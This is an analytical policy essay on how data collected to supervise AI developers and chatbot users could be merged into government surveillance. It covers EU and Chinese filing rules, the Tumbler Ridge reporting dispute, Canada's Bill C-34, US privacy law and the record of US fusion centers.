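
A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To tell whether it needs a licence, a compute provider must know who rents its largest blocks of computing power, and probably who owns those customers. This resembles the know-your-customer proposals for AI oversight, but the purpose is to control exports.

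### What the EU can demand

The European Union has much stronger powers over developer data. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, those that can do many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that build them. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

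Every developer, apart from some that release their models openly, must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers the model's design, how the company trained it, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and document the results. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

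The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to check whether a developer is following the rules. If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for these tests, including the source code. A developer that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

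These powers come close to the supervision Wills proposes. They differ from a merged system because the law limits what officials may do with the data. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it confidential, and delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. A permanent archive that combined developers' files with tax or border records would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

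The weakest point is the phrase "additional information", which could in principle include logs of real conversations, for example if the AI Office wanted to know how a model had helped someone carry out an attack. EU data protection law would then also apply, and officials would have to explain why totals or anonymised extracts were not enough. The EU's protection against merging therefore depends on how strictly officials and courts interpret "necessary".

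### What companies file in China

China began requiring AI companies to file information before the EU did. Its main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls online content. Two separate procedures apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The older procedure is the algorithm registry, which began in March 2022. It covers systems that recommend videos, rank search results or choose what to show each user, and the CAC later extended it to systems that generate content. A company must submit its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and an assessment of the algorithm's risks within ten working days of launching the service. The CAC publishes a short description of each algorithm but not the full assessment.

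The newer procedure follows from rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to pass a security assessment and file the service before launch. It typically submits:

- a report on its own security tests
- its rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model
- its agreement with users

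A 2024 technical standard called for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. Much of the testing concerns political content, and the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

Chinese officials can ask for more during an inspection. Companies must then explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors any technical help they need. Like the EU's rules, China's require officials to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

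Most of this is developer data, and a list of blocked keywords reveals little about any particular user. However, the 2023 rules also require companies to keep records of users who break the law with their services and report them to the authorities. Seven government bodies issued the rules jointly, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. China therefore has a legal route for both developer data and user data to reach the state. It is not publicly known whether anyone combines the two with each other or with other state records.

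### What governments receive, join and analyse

An agency may already be using AI to search or summarise the reports it receives, without having announced it. That would be a small step if the reports concern a few companies and stay with the agency that collected them. A merged system would also require the agency to connect those reports to other records, and the laws differ most on whether an agency is allowed to do that.

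| Jurisdiction | Data received | Who receives it | May officials join it with other records? | Does AI analyse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Incident reports, through a channel still under construction | Task force; final recipients not publicly known | No published rule for the channel | Not publicly known |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Officials may pass incident reports to other state bodies and the federal government; further joining not publicly known | Not publicly known |
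| European Union | Technical documents, test results, incident reports and, if needed, access to models | AI Office; national authorities in some cases | Only within strict limits on purpose, necessity and storage | Not publicly known |
| China | Algorithm details, security assessments, keyword lists, test questions and reports of unlawful use | CAC and other authorities | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

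## How can data collected to supervise AI be used to watch people?

Data gathered to supervise AI can be used to watch people in four steps. A company passes a user's chats to officials as evidence about safety. Officials match the user's account with other records through a phone number, payment card or similar identifier. A later law, order or policy permits a new use for the combined records. An AI then reads all of them, a task that would be far too expensive to have people do.

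Imagine a case in which everyone follows the rules in force at the time. A novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison a reservoir. The company's filter flags the question, and the company sends her phone number and recent chats to an oversight agency. The agency matches the number with her tax and employment records, sees that she writes thrillers, and closes the case but keeps the file. Two years later, a new government lets immigration officers search the agency's database. They ask the agency's AI to list everyone who may have helped migrants avoid arrest. The novelist is on the list because she asked in one of those chats how to advise a neighbour who feared deportation.

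### How chats become safety evidence

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company searches chats for signs of danger. Automated systems, some of them reasoning models, scan what users write. Trained employees then review whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since a single sentence about violence is often ambiguous. A review of one alarming message may therefore include many harmless ones. If the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

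Governments get relatively little of this material through police requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts between January and June 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 in emergencies. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75, 224 and 10 in the same categories for the previous six months. The company disclosed content from 84 accounts in that earlier period. Requests are rising fast but are still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

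Reports that companies are required to make far outnumber police requests. In the same half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Police have to request content case by case, while a company with a duty to report does so whenever it finds relevant material. A similar duty for other dangers could lead companies to hand over much more user data than they do now in response to police requests.

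### How a shared identifier undoes anonymity

Most chat accounts come with an email address, and many with a phone number or payment card, so an agency can easily match them with other records. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, notes that someone who once connected an anonymous TikTok account to a shop to get a discount may have linked it to a real name and perhaps a home address. The crackdown on protesters that opens the article is imaginary, but it relies on data that US agencies can legally buy.

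Deleting names and numbers from records doesn't necessarily make them anonymous, because a person's behaviour can be as distinctive as a phone number. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records showed which antenna each phone had used and in which hour, but no names. The researchers picked a few random points from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

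Blurring the data helped little. In the study, uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the data's resolution in time or space. Recording times a tenth as precisely would therefore reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

The study measured how many records were unique, and the researchers did not put names to them. To name the person behind a record, someone would need to know from another source where that person had been at four particular times. A stranger might struggle to find out, but a merged oversight system could already hold records of border crossings, card payments and police stops. The study did not examine chats. Some would be harder to trace to a person than a phone's movements, while others would be easier because users type in their own names, employers or illnesses.

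### How old data gets a new purpose

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March 2026 to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

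The purpose was still public safety, and few people would object to finding a threat that reviewers had missed. But users wrote those messages when the standard for calling the police was narrower. A company or agency that keeps old chats can judge them by rules that did not exist when people wrote them.

On March 20, 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos". It directed agencies, as far as the law allowed, to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to remove internal rules that stood in the way. It also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in third-party databases. The stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse.

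Immigration enforcement and voter checks became prominent uses of linked data. In 2025, the federal government connected Social Security records to SAVE, its system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. State officials could then use SAVE to check the citizenship of large numbers of registered voters. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000.

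Courts have limited some of this sharing and allowed some of it:

- **Tax records:** In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement between the IRS and ICE. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in a separate case, finding that the IRS had probably broken the tax code's confidentiality rules.
- **Social Security records:** Judge Ellen Hollander restricted access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team. The Supreme Court lifted those restrictions in June 2025 while the case continued.
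- **Medicaid records:** Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped ICE from using several states' data from this public health insurance programme. In December 2025 he ruled that ICE could have basic details such as addresses, but kept medical information off limits.

Critics of linking the data could later cite the Social Security case. In January 2026, the Justice Department told the court that a DOGE team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results. The Social Security Administration had not seen evidence that anyone shared its data with the group.

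The outcome in these cases depended heavily on the law that governed each set of records. Tax returns have strong protection because Congress wrote detailed rules for them. The general federal privacy law, the Privacy Act of 1974, is weaker because it lets an agency share records for a "routine use" that the agency itself has announced. The law creating a merged oversight system would therefore need to include strong protection for user data, since a later executive order might override a promise to use the data only for AI safety.

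### What it costs to read everything

For a long time, governments could collect more data than they could read. Ball, who worked on The Guardian's coverage of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass data collection but, when Congress asked for successes, could show only that the system had helped catch one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

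Language models remove much of that limit. Anthropic set the price of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, at $1 per million tokens of text that the model reads and $5 per million that it writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an agency wants to check a billion chats of 1,000 tokens each and get a 50-token note on every one:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human readers |
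|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 billion × 1,000 tokens × $1 per million = $1 million | 1 billion × 750 words at 250 words a minute = 50 million hours |
| Writing notes | 1 billion × 50 tokens × $5 per million = $250,000 | Not included |
| Total | $1.25 million | $1.5 billion at $30 an hour |

Human readers would cost 1,200 times as much as using AI, and 25,000 of them would need a year to do the work. The agency could also use a model ten times as expensive to recheck the most suspicious 1% of chats, which would raise the AI bill by only about 10%.

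Monitoring an entire chatbot service would also be affordable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If each message and its reply came to 500 tokens, Haiku could read them all for about $9 million a week, or roughly $470 million a year, which is 67 cents per user. Bostrom's imaginary system of cameras and microphones would cost about $140 per person, though it would also capture what people do away from their computers.

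These sums leave out the costs of storage, record matching and investigating whatever the AI flags. False alarms could make those investigations very expensive, but a government that only wants a profile of each critic doesn't need to investigate anything.

### What US law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. Police often need a warrant, which a judge grants only for good reason, to search where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the phone numbers a suspect had dialled. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every AI chat unprotected, because the user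 sends it to a company.

Courts have narrowed the doctrine as companies have come to hold more of people's private information. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points to two main cases. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails more protection than business records, even though an email provider stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police should have gotten a warrant before obtaining 127 days of a suspect's phone locations.

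After *Carpenter*, judges tend to ask how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether people can avoid producing it. Chats are clearly revealing, and they cover a growing part of people's lives. It is harder to show that people can't avoid producing them, because people choose what to type. De Mello Barreto expects that choice to matter less as AI becomes part of ordinary software people need for work. A court could well require a warrant for chats, but the safest protection would be a law requiring one.

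### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company can generally search its own service without a warrant. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court relied on this difference, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government forced a company to scan every chat, judges might treat the company as a government agent and the scan as a government search.

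A law that only requires reporting is therefore easier to defend in court, but companies can avoid it. As de Mello Barreto points out, a company may stop looking if it has to report whatever it finds. It could also run its models on users' own devices, where it can't see the chats.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the same appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have ruled differently in similar cases. A merged oversight system would constantly pass on chats that no employee had read, because its AI would flag far more than employees could check.

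### Buying what a warrant would otherwise protect

Agencies can avoid some of these limits by paying for data. *Carpenter* concerned records that police had compelled phone companies to hand over. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available location data. Its staff had searched the location data it bought on Americans five times in the previous two and a half years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

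AI companies do not ordinarily sell chat logs, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits when communications companies may disclose what users write. They can disclose it with the user's consent, in response to proper legal process, or when someone is in immediate danger. Purchased data would mainly help the government identify users and learn about the rest of their lives. For example, an agency with a phone number from a safety report could buy a record of where that phone had been.

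### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, is now building the federal channel for AI incident reports.

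The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with AI. He said the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Ross Andersen reported in The Atlantic that the final talks broke down partly because the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, which could include their questions to chatbots.

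Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. After criticism, it added terms that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon was conducting or planning such surveillance. It does suggest that officials distinguished "mass surveillance" from the analysis of data they could lawfully obtain, and did not want a supplier to decide where the line was. For several weeks, the main obstacle to one possible use of AI on Americans' data was a clause in a company's contract. A government can change suppliers or, as in Mali, run a model on its own computers.

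### How people behave when they think someone is watching

Surveillance can affect people whom officials never investigate. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether Wikipedia readers became more cautious after June 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US online surveillance. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

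Views of these articles had been rising before the leaks, but they dropped by nearly 30% in June 2013 and then kept declining. This fits the idea that people avoided lawful reading because they feared how it might look.

The study counted page views of encyclopedia articles on terrorism, so it could not show who had stopped reading them or why. Interest in terrorism also changes with the news, and a sudden change after one event is weaker evidence than an experiment. The finding is still a reason for concern about chatbots, because a chat usually reveals more than the title of an article. People who expect officials to read their chats may not ask about suicidal thoughts, an illegal debt or a violent partner. The system would then deter people from seeking help and miss some of the warning signs it was meant to find.

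### Tumbler Ridge and the case for sharing

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI's head of global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Solomon that an automated system had detected the killer's account in June 2025 and employees had reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

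After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The company's system for catching banned users who returned had missed her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would report the first account if it discovered it today. A user no longer has to discuss a target, method and time before the company can consider the threat imminent.

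British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September. The province claims that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of similar claims from victims and their families, arguing that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

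A supporter of merged oversight could make a strong argument from this case. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. OpenAI had the chats but did not know about the visits, and the police had not seen the chats. Either record alone might have looked ambiguous, but together they could have justified another visit to the home.

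But that would not have required a database of everyone's chats. OpenAI had already found the account and had a person review it. If it had called the police, they could have checked their own files on one named person. Pooling data would have helped more if no company had noticed the danger, or if the attacker had spread her plans across several chatbots. It is also uncertain whether a call in June would have stopped an attack the following February.

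The government has also found it hard to learn what happened afterwards. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the chats. The province's privacy commissioner then ordered the company to produce information about its practices and its exchanges with the attacker, and OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). This is a good argument for letting an independent body demand records after a serious incident. That power could be limited to one person's account.

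### The reporting rules that Canada is considering

Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would cover large AI chatbots as well as social media. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation if the user expressed an intention to hurt someone, and direct the user to human help. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The summary does not describe a duty to report every threat.

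The commission could still put heavy pressure on companies. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) says it could summon witnesses, demand documents and send in inspectors with a court's permission. Fines for offences could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, objects that companies would have to monitor every chat to find the ones they must interrupt. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, Neilson argues that vague duties and large fines would encourage companies to send borderline cases to the police. The police could then receive private conversations they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain.

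The second objection is more persuasive than the first. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it can respond to a threat without anyone else reading or storing the conversation. The privacy risk grows when a company keeps a record of the threat and passes it on. The bill leaves much of how records are kept and shared to guidelines that the commission has yet to write. It also excludes private messaging between people to protect their privacy, although someone may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a friend.

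Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, oppose centring the response on mandatory police reports, which they warn would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that may conflict with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They take seriously OpenAI's worry that unannounced police visits could harm young people, but do not think the company alone should decide when to call the police. They want a regulator to examine how companies assess risk, design their chatbots and make that decision. Geist (2026) likewise proposes starting with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Both proposals rely mainly on developer data, and a regulator could have used either to question OpenAI's threshold for calling the police before the attack, without reading anyone's chats.

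A House of Commons committee is expected to take up amendments to the bill in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). If the bill passes, the new regulator will probably take 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Until then, AI companies will largely decide for themselves which conversations to report to Canadian police.

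## How have US fusion centers behaved?

Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, an AI company and the police each had part of the relevant information, as US agencies did before the attacks of September 11, 2001. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles. A state trooper in Oklahoma stopped him for speeding in April 2001, but the CIA had not yet put him on a watchlist, so the trooper only gave him a ticket. Five months later he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

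States and cities began opening fusion centers in about 2003 to close such gaps. The national commission on the attacks called for much wider sharing of intelligence in 2004, and Congress wrote the centers into law in 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), their two main jobs were to pass national intelligence to local police and to analyse possible terrorist activity that the police had noticed.

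US fusion centers are probably the closest American precedent for combining state records with private data to look for threats. However, they do not supervise the companies that take part, and for most of their history people, rather than AI, have read the data.

### Who runs the centers and who takes part

State and local governments own and run the centers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) helps pay for them and sends some of its own intelligence officers to work there. Joseph Mabin, a deputy police chief, told a House committee that federal grants had helped establish the Kansas City center, which he called the region's "primary intelligence hub" (Mabin, 2026, *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*). In a statement published with Mabin's, Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, told the committee that the network has 80 centers, where more than 3,200 people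 from government and private companies work together.

Companies provide fusion centers with analysts, tips from their security guards and information about their own sites. Data brokers sell the centers commercially available information. The centers give companies threat bulletins and briefings, and sometimes a desk in the center. In 2007, Boeing planned to place an analyst in the Seattle center. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that the centers collect information about private citizens and often share it with companies as well as other agencies. Some of the people handling this information work for private contractors. POGO's *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors* faults Senate investigators for ignoring this subject.

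When a fusion center has federal, state and local staff, it can be hard to tell whose rules apply. In a 2007 report, the ACLU warned that such a center could engage in "policy shopping", collecting data under whichever agency's rules are loosest.

### How a suspicious activity report travels

Much of the centers' raw material comes from suspicious activity reports. (Banks file a different document with the same name.) Under the national system that the federal government set up around 2010, a report usually takes five steps:

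1. A police officer, security guard or member of the public notices something odd, such as a man photographing the supports of a bridge.
2. The local police write it up and send it to a fusion center.
3. An analyst compares it with a federal list of behaviours and decides whether it is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism.
4. If so, the center enters it in a shared system such as the FBI's eGuardian, where other centers and federal agencies can find it.
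5. An FBI task force decides whether to investigate.

The third step matters most to the person reported. "Reasonably indicative" is a lower standard than the "reasonable suspicion" that federal rules require before police add someone to a federally funded criminal intelligence database. The man at the bridge may therefore end up in a national system even though the police have too little evidence to open an intelligence file on him.

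Such reports could travel far even before the national system existed. In 2004, private guards near Boston told James Prigoff, a photographer, to stop photographing a gas tank with a well-known rainbow painted on it. Some months later, counterterrorism agents came to his home in California. Prigoff and four other men later sued over the federal standard for suspicious activity reports, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2019. The ACLU also had to sue the FBI for records about eGuardian, according to its *Fusion Centers Too Much Bad Information*.

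Analysts often don't learn what became of their reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed state and local officials for a 2013 review of the system. The officials generally thought the process worked but wanted the FBI to tell them more about how it used their reports. Without that feedback, analysts who forward useless reports have little reason to forward fewer.

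### What the Senate subcommittee found

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the most detailed investigation of the centers, which took its Republican and Democratic staff two years. Its October 2012 report, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, covers April 1, 2009 to April 30, 2010. The staff read every intelligence report that DHS officers at the centers drafted for wider circulation in that period.

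| What the subcommittee counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Draft reports reviewed | 610 |
| Drafts that DHS cancelled | 188 (31% of drafts) |
| Cancelled drafts that had raised privacy or civil liberties concerns | 40 |
| Unclassified reports that DHS published | 386 |
| Published unclassified reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 (24% of those published) |

DHS reviewers in Washington cancelled many draft reports that contained nothing useful. One draft described two men in a fishing boat near the Mexican border who avoided eye contact, and noted that their boat sat low in the water. A reviewer replied that people fishing in an unusual place might mean something but did not meet the threshold for a report.

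Other drafts described activity that the US Constitution protects. A California draft concerned a leaflet in which the Mongols motorcycle club advised members to be polite if police stopped them and to choose a designated driver if they were drinking. The supervisor who cancelled the draft wrote that it described nothing "illegal or even remotely objectionable". Another center wrote about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

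The reviewers stopped nearly a third of the drafts before other agencies saw them. But DHS kept many of the cancelled drafts for a year or more, including some about people it had no good reason to keep on file.

Even the 94 reports connected with terrorism were often of little use. DHS published many of them months after receiving the information. More than a quarter seemed to duplicate reports that the FBI already shared through a faster process, and some repeated information from public websites. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot.

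The subcommittee also examined four successes that DHS had claimed for the centers. One involved the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the FBI was already investigating the plot's leader when Colorado's center began to help. The subcommittee could not confirm that the centers had contributed as much as DHS said, or that no one else would have provided the same help.

Much of the problem lay in how DHS managed its officers. It gave them as little as a week of training in intelligence reporting before sending them out, and it judged them partly by how many reports they filed. A former official who had reviewed the reports described "a lot of data clogging the system with no value".

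DHS could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers since 2003. The range is so wide because the money passed through general security grants, and DHS did not reliably track how states used them. The San Diego center bought 55 flat-screen televisions, partly for "open-source monitoring," which its staff admitted meant watching the news.

### How the centers' defenders replied

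According to Security Magazine, DHS called the Senate report outdated and inaccurate, and complained that it focused on the information the centers produced and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. A DHS spokesman also said the investigators had refused to look at relevant data.

The complaint about scope is fair. The subcommittee counted reports that federal officers wrote for other agencies, but centers also answer questions from local detectives and warn police about threats that others have found. Help given by phone would not appear among the 610 drafts. Tom Coburn, the Republican senator who began the investigation, went beyond its evidence. His staff had reviewed 13 months of reports, but he told NPR, "We've not had one piece of actionable intelligence in nine years" (Johnson 2012, *Report Slams Counterterrorism Fusion Centers*).

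The subcommittee's parent, the Senate Homeland Security Committee, also disagreed with it. Dansky reports that the committee issued a statement crediting the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The House Homeland Security Committee visited 32 centers and concluded in 2013 that they were a national asset, but it criticised DHS for measuring the quantity of reports instead of their quality, which made the centers' value hard to judge.

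The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *2012 Fusion Center Assessment* graded the centers on their capabilities, and state and local leaders could use the data to fill gaps and justify requests for money. However, a center can score well without ever finding a threat. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that DHS was starting to assess the centers' results but still needed to account more accurately for the federal money they received.

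Sena's 2026 testimony gives more specific examples of success. Days before that year's Super Bowl in Santa Clara, analysts in Sacramento noticed that a man had posted online about flying a drone into the restricted airspace above the stadium. He had been convicted of doing the same thing in 2017, when he dropped objects from the drone. The Sacramento center warned the Bay Area center, and police seized the drone. In the weeks before the game, analysts also combined tips, online clues and police reports for a campaign against human trafficking. Police and charities contacted 83 victims, ten of them minors, and officers arrested 29 suspected traffickers.

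Pooling information seems to have brought real benefits in both cases. But Sena represents the centers and chose the examples, and none involved uncovering a terrorist plot. He also acknowledged that threat reporting "remains fragmented" after more than two decades of work on it. Several sharing platforms ran at the same time during the Super Bowl, and staff often have to type the same information into more than one system.

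### How the centers moved from terrorism to crime and protest

Many centers now describe their mission as "all crimes" or "all hazards". Terrorism is rare, but local police always have drug, gang and burglary cases that a center can help with. The state and local governments that run the centers also have good reason to want that help. *The Emerging Politics of DHS Fusion Centers* (Monahan and Palmer, 2009) reviewed press coverage of the centers and identified this expansion as one of the main concerns. The sociologist Brendan McQuade studied centers in New York and New Jersey for *Pacifying the Homeland* (2019) and found that they did little against terrorism and much more to support ordinary policing, especially of poor people.

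Part of this change was open and deliberate, so it only loosely fits Koops's definition of function creep. Few people would want analysts to ignore child trafficking because it isn't terrorism. But politicians justified the centers as a way to prevent another September 11, and people who would accept broad data collection for that purpose might not accept it for burglary.

The centers have also repeatedly treated political views as warning signs. In 2009, Missouri's center told police that support for third-party candidates or for the Republican congressman Ron Paul could be a sign of militia membership. The same year, Virginia's center described some universities, including historically black ones, as possible hubs for terrorism. Files that hackers released in the 2020 BlueLeaks breach include bulletins about Black Lives Matter protests.

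In 2015 an investigator at the fusion center run by Oregon's Department of Justice tried out software that searched social media for terms such as #BlackLivesMatter. The search found posts by Erious Johnson, the department's own director of civil rights. Johnson had posted the logo of the hip-hop group Public Enemy, which shows a figure in the crosshairs of a gun, and the investigator took it for a threat to the police. Johnson sued, and the state later settled.

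George Loder, a Maine state trooper, said his superiors had punished him for objecting that the state's fusion center was illegally keeping information about people, including gun buyers and opponents of a power line. In 2022 a federal jury awarded him $300,000 for retaliation. The jury did not have to decide whether the center had broken the law, so the verdict is better evidence of how the police treated internal criticism than of what the center collected.

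Companies have sometimes limited what the centers could do. In a 2017 report that drew on a survey of the centers, a House committee objected that social media companies had restricted the centers' access to their data. The companies could do this because they supplied the data voluntarily. A law requiring AI companies to supply user data would remove that check.

### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

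Even a very accurate search for terrorists would mostly flag innocent people, because terrorists are so rare in the population (their "base rate" is low). Suppose 300 people in a population of 300 million are real threats, and a screen correctly flags 99% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It would flag 297 real threats and about 3 million innocent people.

The screen flags 297 of the 300 real threats. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 299,999,700 people, which is about 3 million. The share of flags that are right is therefore

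297 ÷ (297 + 2,999,997) ≈ 0.0001,

or roughly one in 10,000. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million.

AI makes screening cheap but does not eliminate these false alarms. By the earlier estimate, a small language model could read a billion chats and write a note on each for $1.25 million. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to check 10 million chats. Checking them at half an hour each and $30 an hour would cost $150 million, 120 times as much as the AI.

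A supporter of merged oversight could reply that this is exactly why officials need more kinds of data. They could run everyone whom the first screen flags through a second one that uses different records, and then a third. If each screen is 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others, the results improve quickly:

| Stage | Real threats still flagged | Other people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
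|---|---|---|---|
| After one screen | 297 | 3 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After two | 294 | 30,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| After three | 291 | 300 | About half |

The arithmetic is correct, but real screens are rarely independent. Three AI models that read the same chats would probably all misjudge the same thriller writer. Tax and travel records would supply newer evidence, though it is hard to see how they could identify future attackers with 99% accuracy. Officials would also have to open the files of 3 million innocent people to run the second screen.

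In 2011, the Illinois fusion center reported that Russian hackers had destroyed a water pump. It had mistakenly linked the pump's burnout to a log-in from Russia in the water system's computer records. DHS repeated the claim as fact in a briefing to Congress and the intelligence agencies, but the FBI found no attack. A contractor had logged in while on holiday in Russia, months before the pump failed, and a phone call to him could have explained the log-in.

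The rarity of terrorists explains only part of the centers' poor record, because the centers never screened the whole population uniformly. Poor training and pressure to file reports would have produced useless reports even if terrorists had been common. The centers do better when they start from a specific lead. The man with the drone had announced his plan and had done the same thing before, and real threats are not rare among people who have done both.

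### What carries over to AI oversight

The calculation applies to a system that searches AI users for would-be terrorists. Very few chatbot users are planning an attack, while many more ask about poisons or viruses for work, school or fiction. Such a system would keep producing false alarms even if its managers avoided every mistake DHS made.

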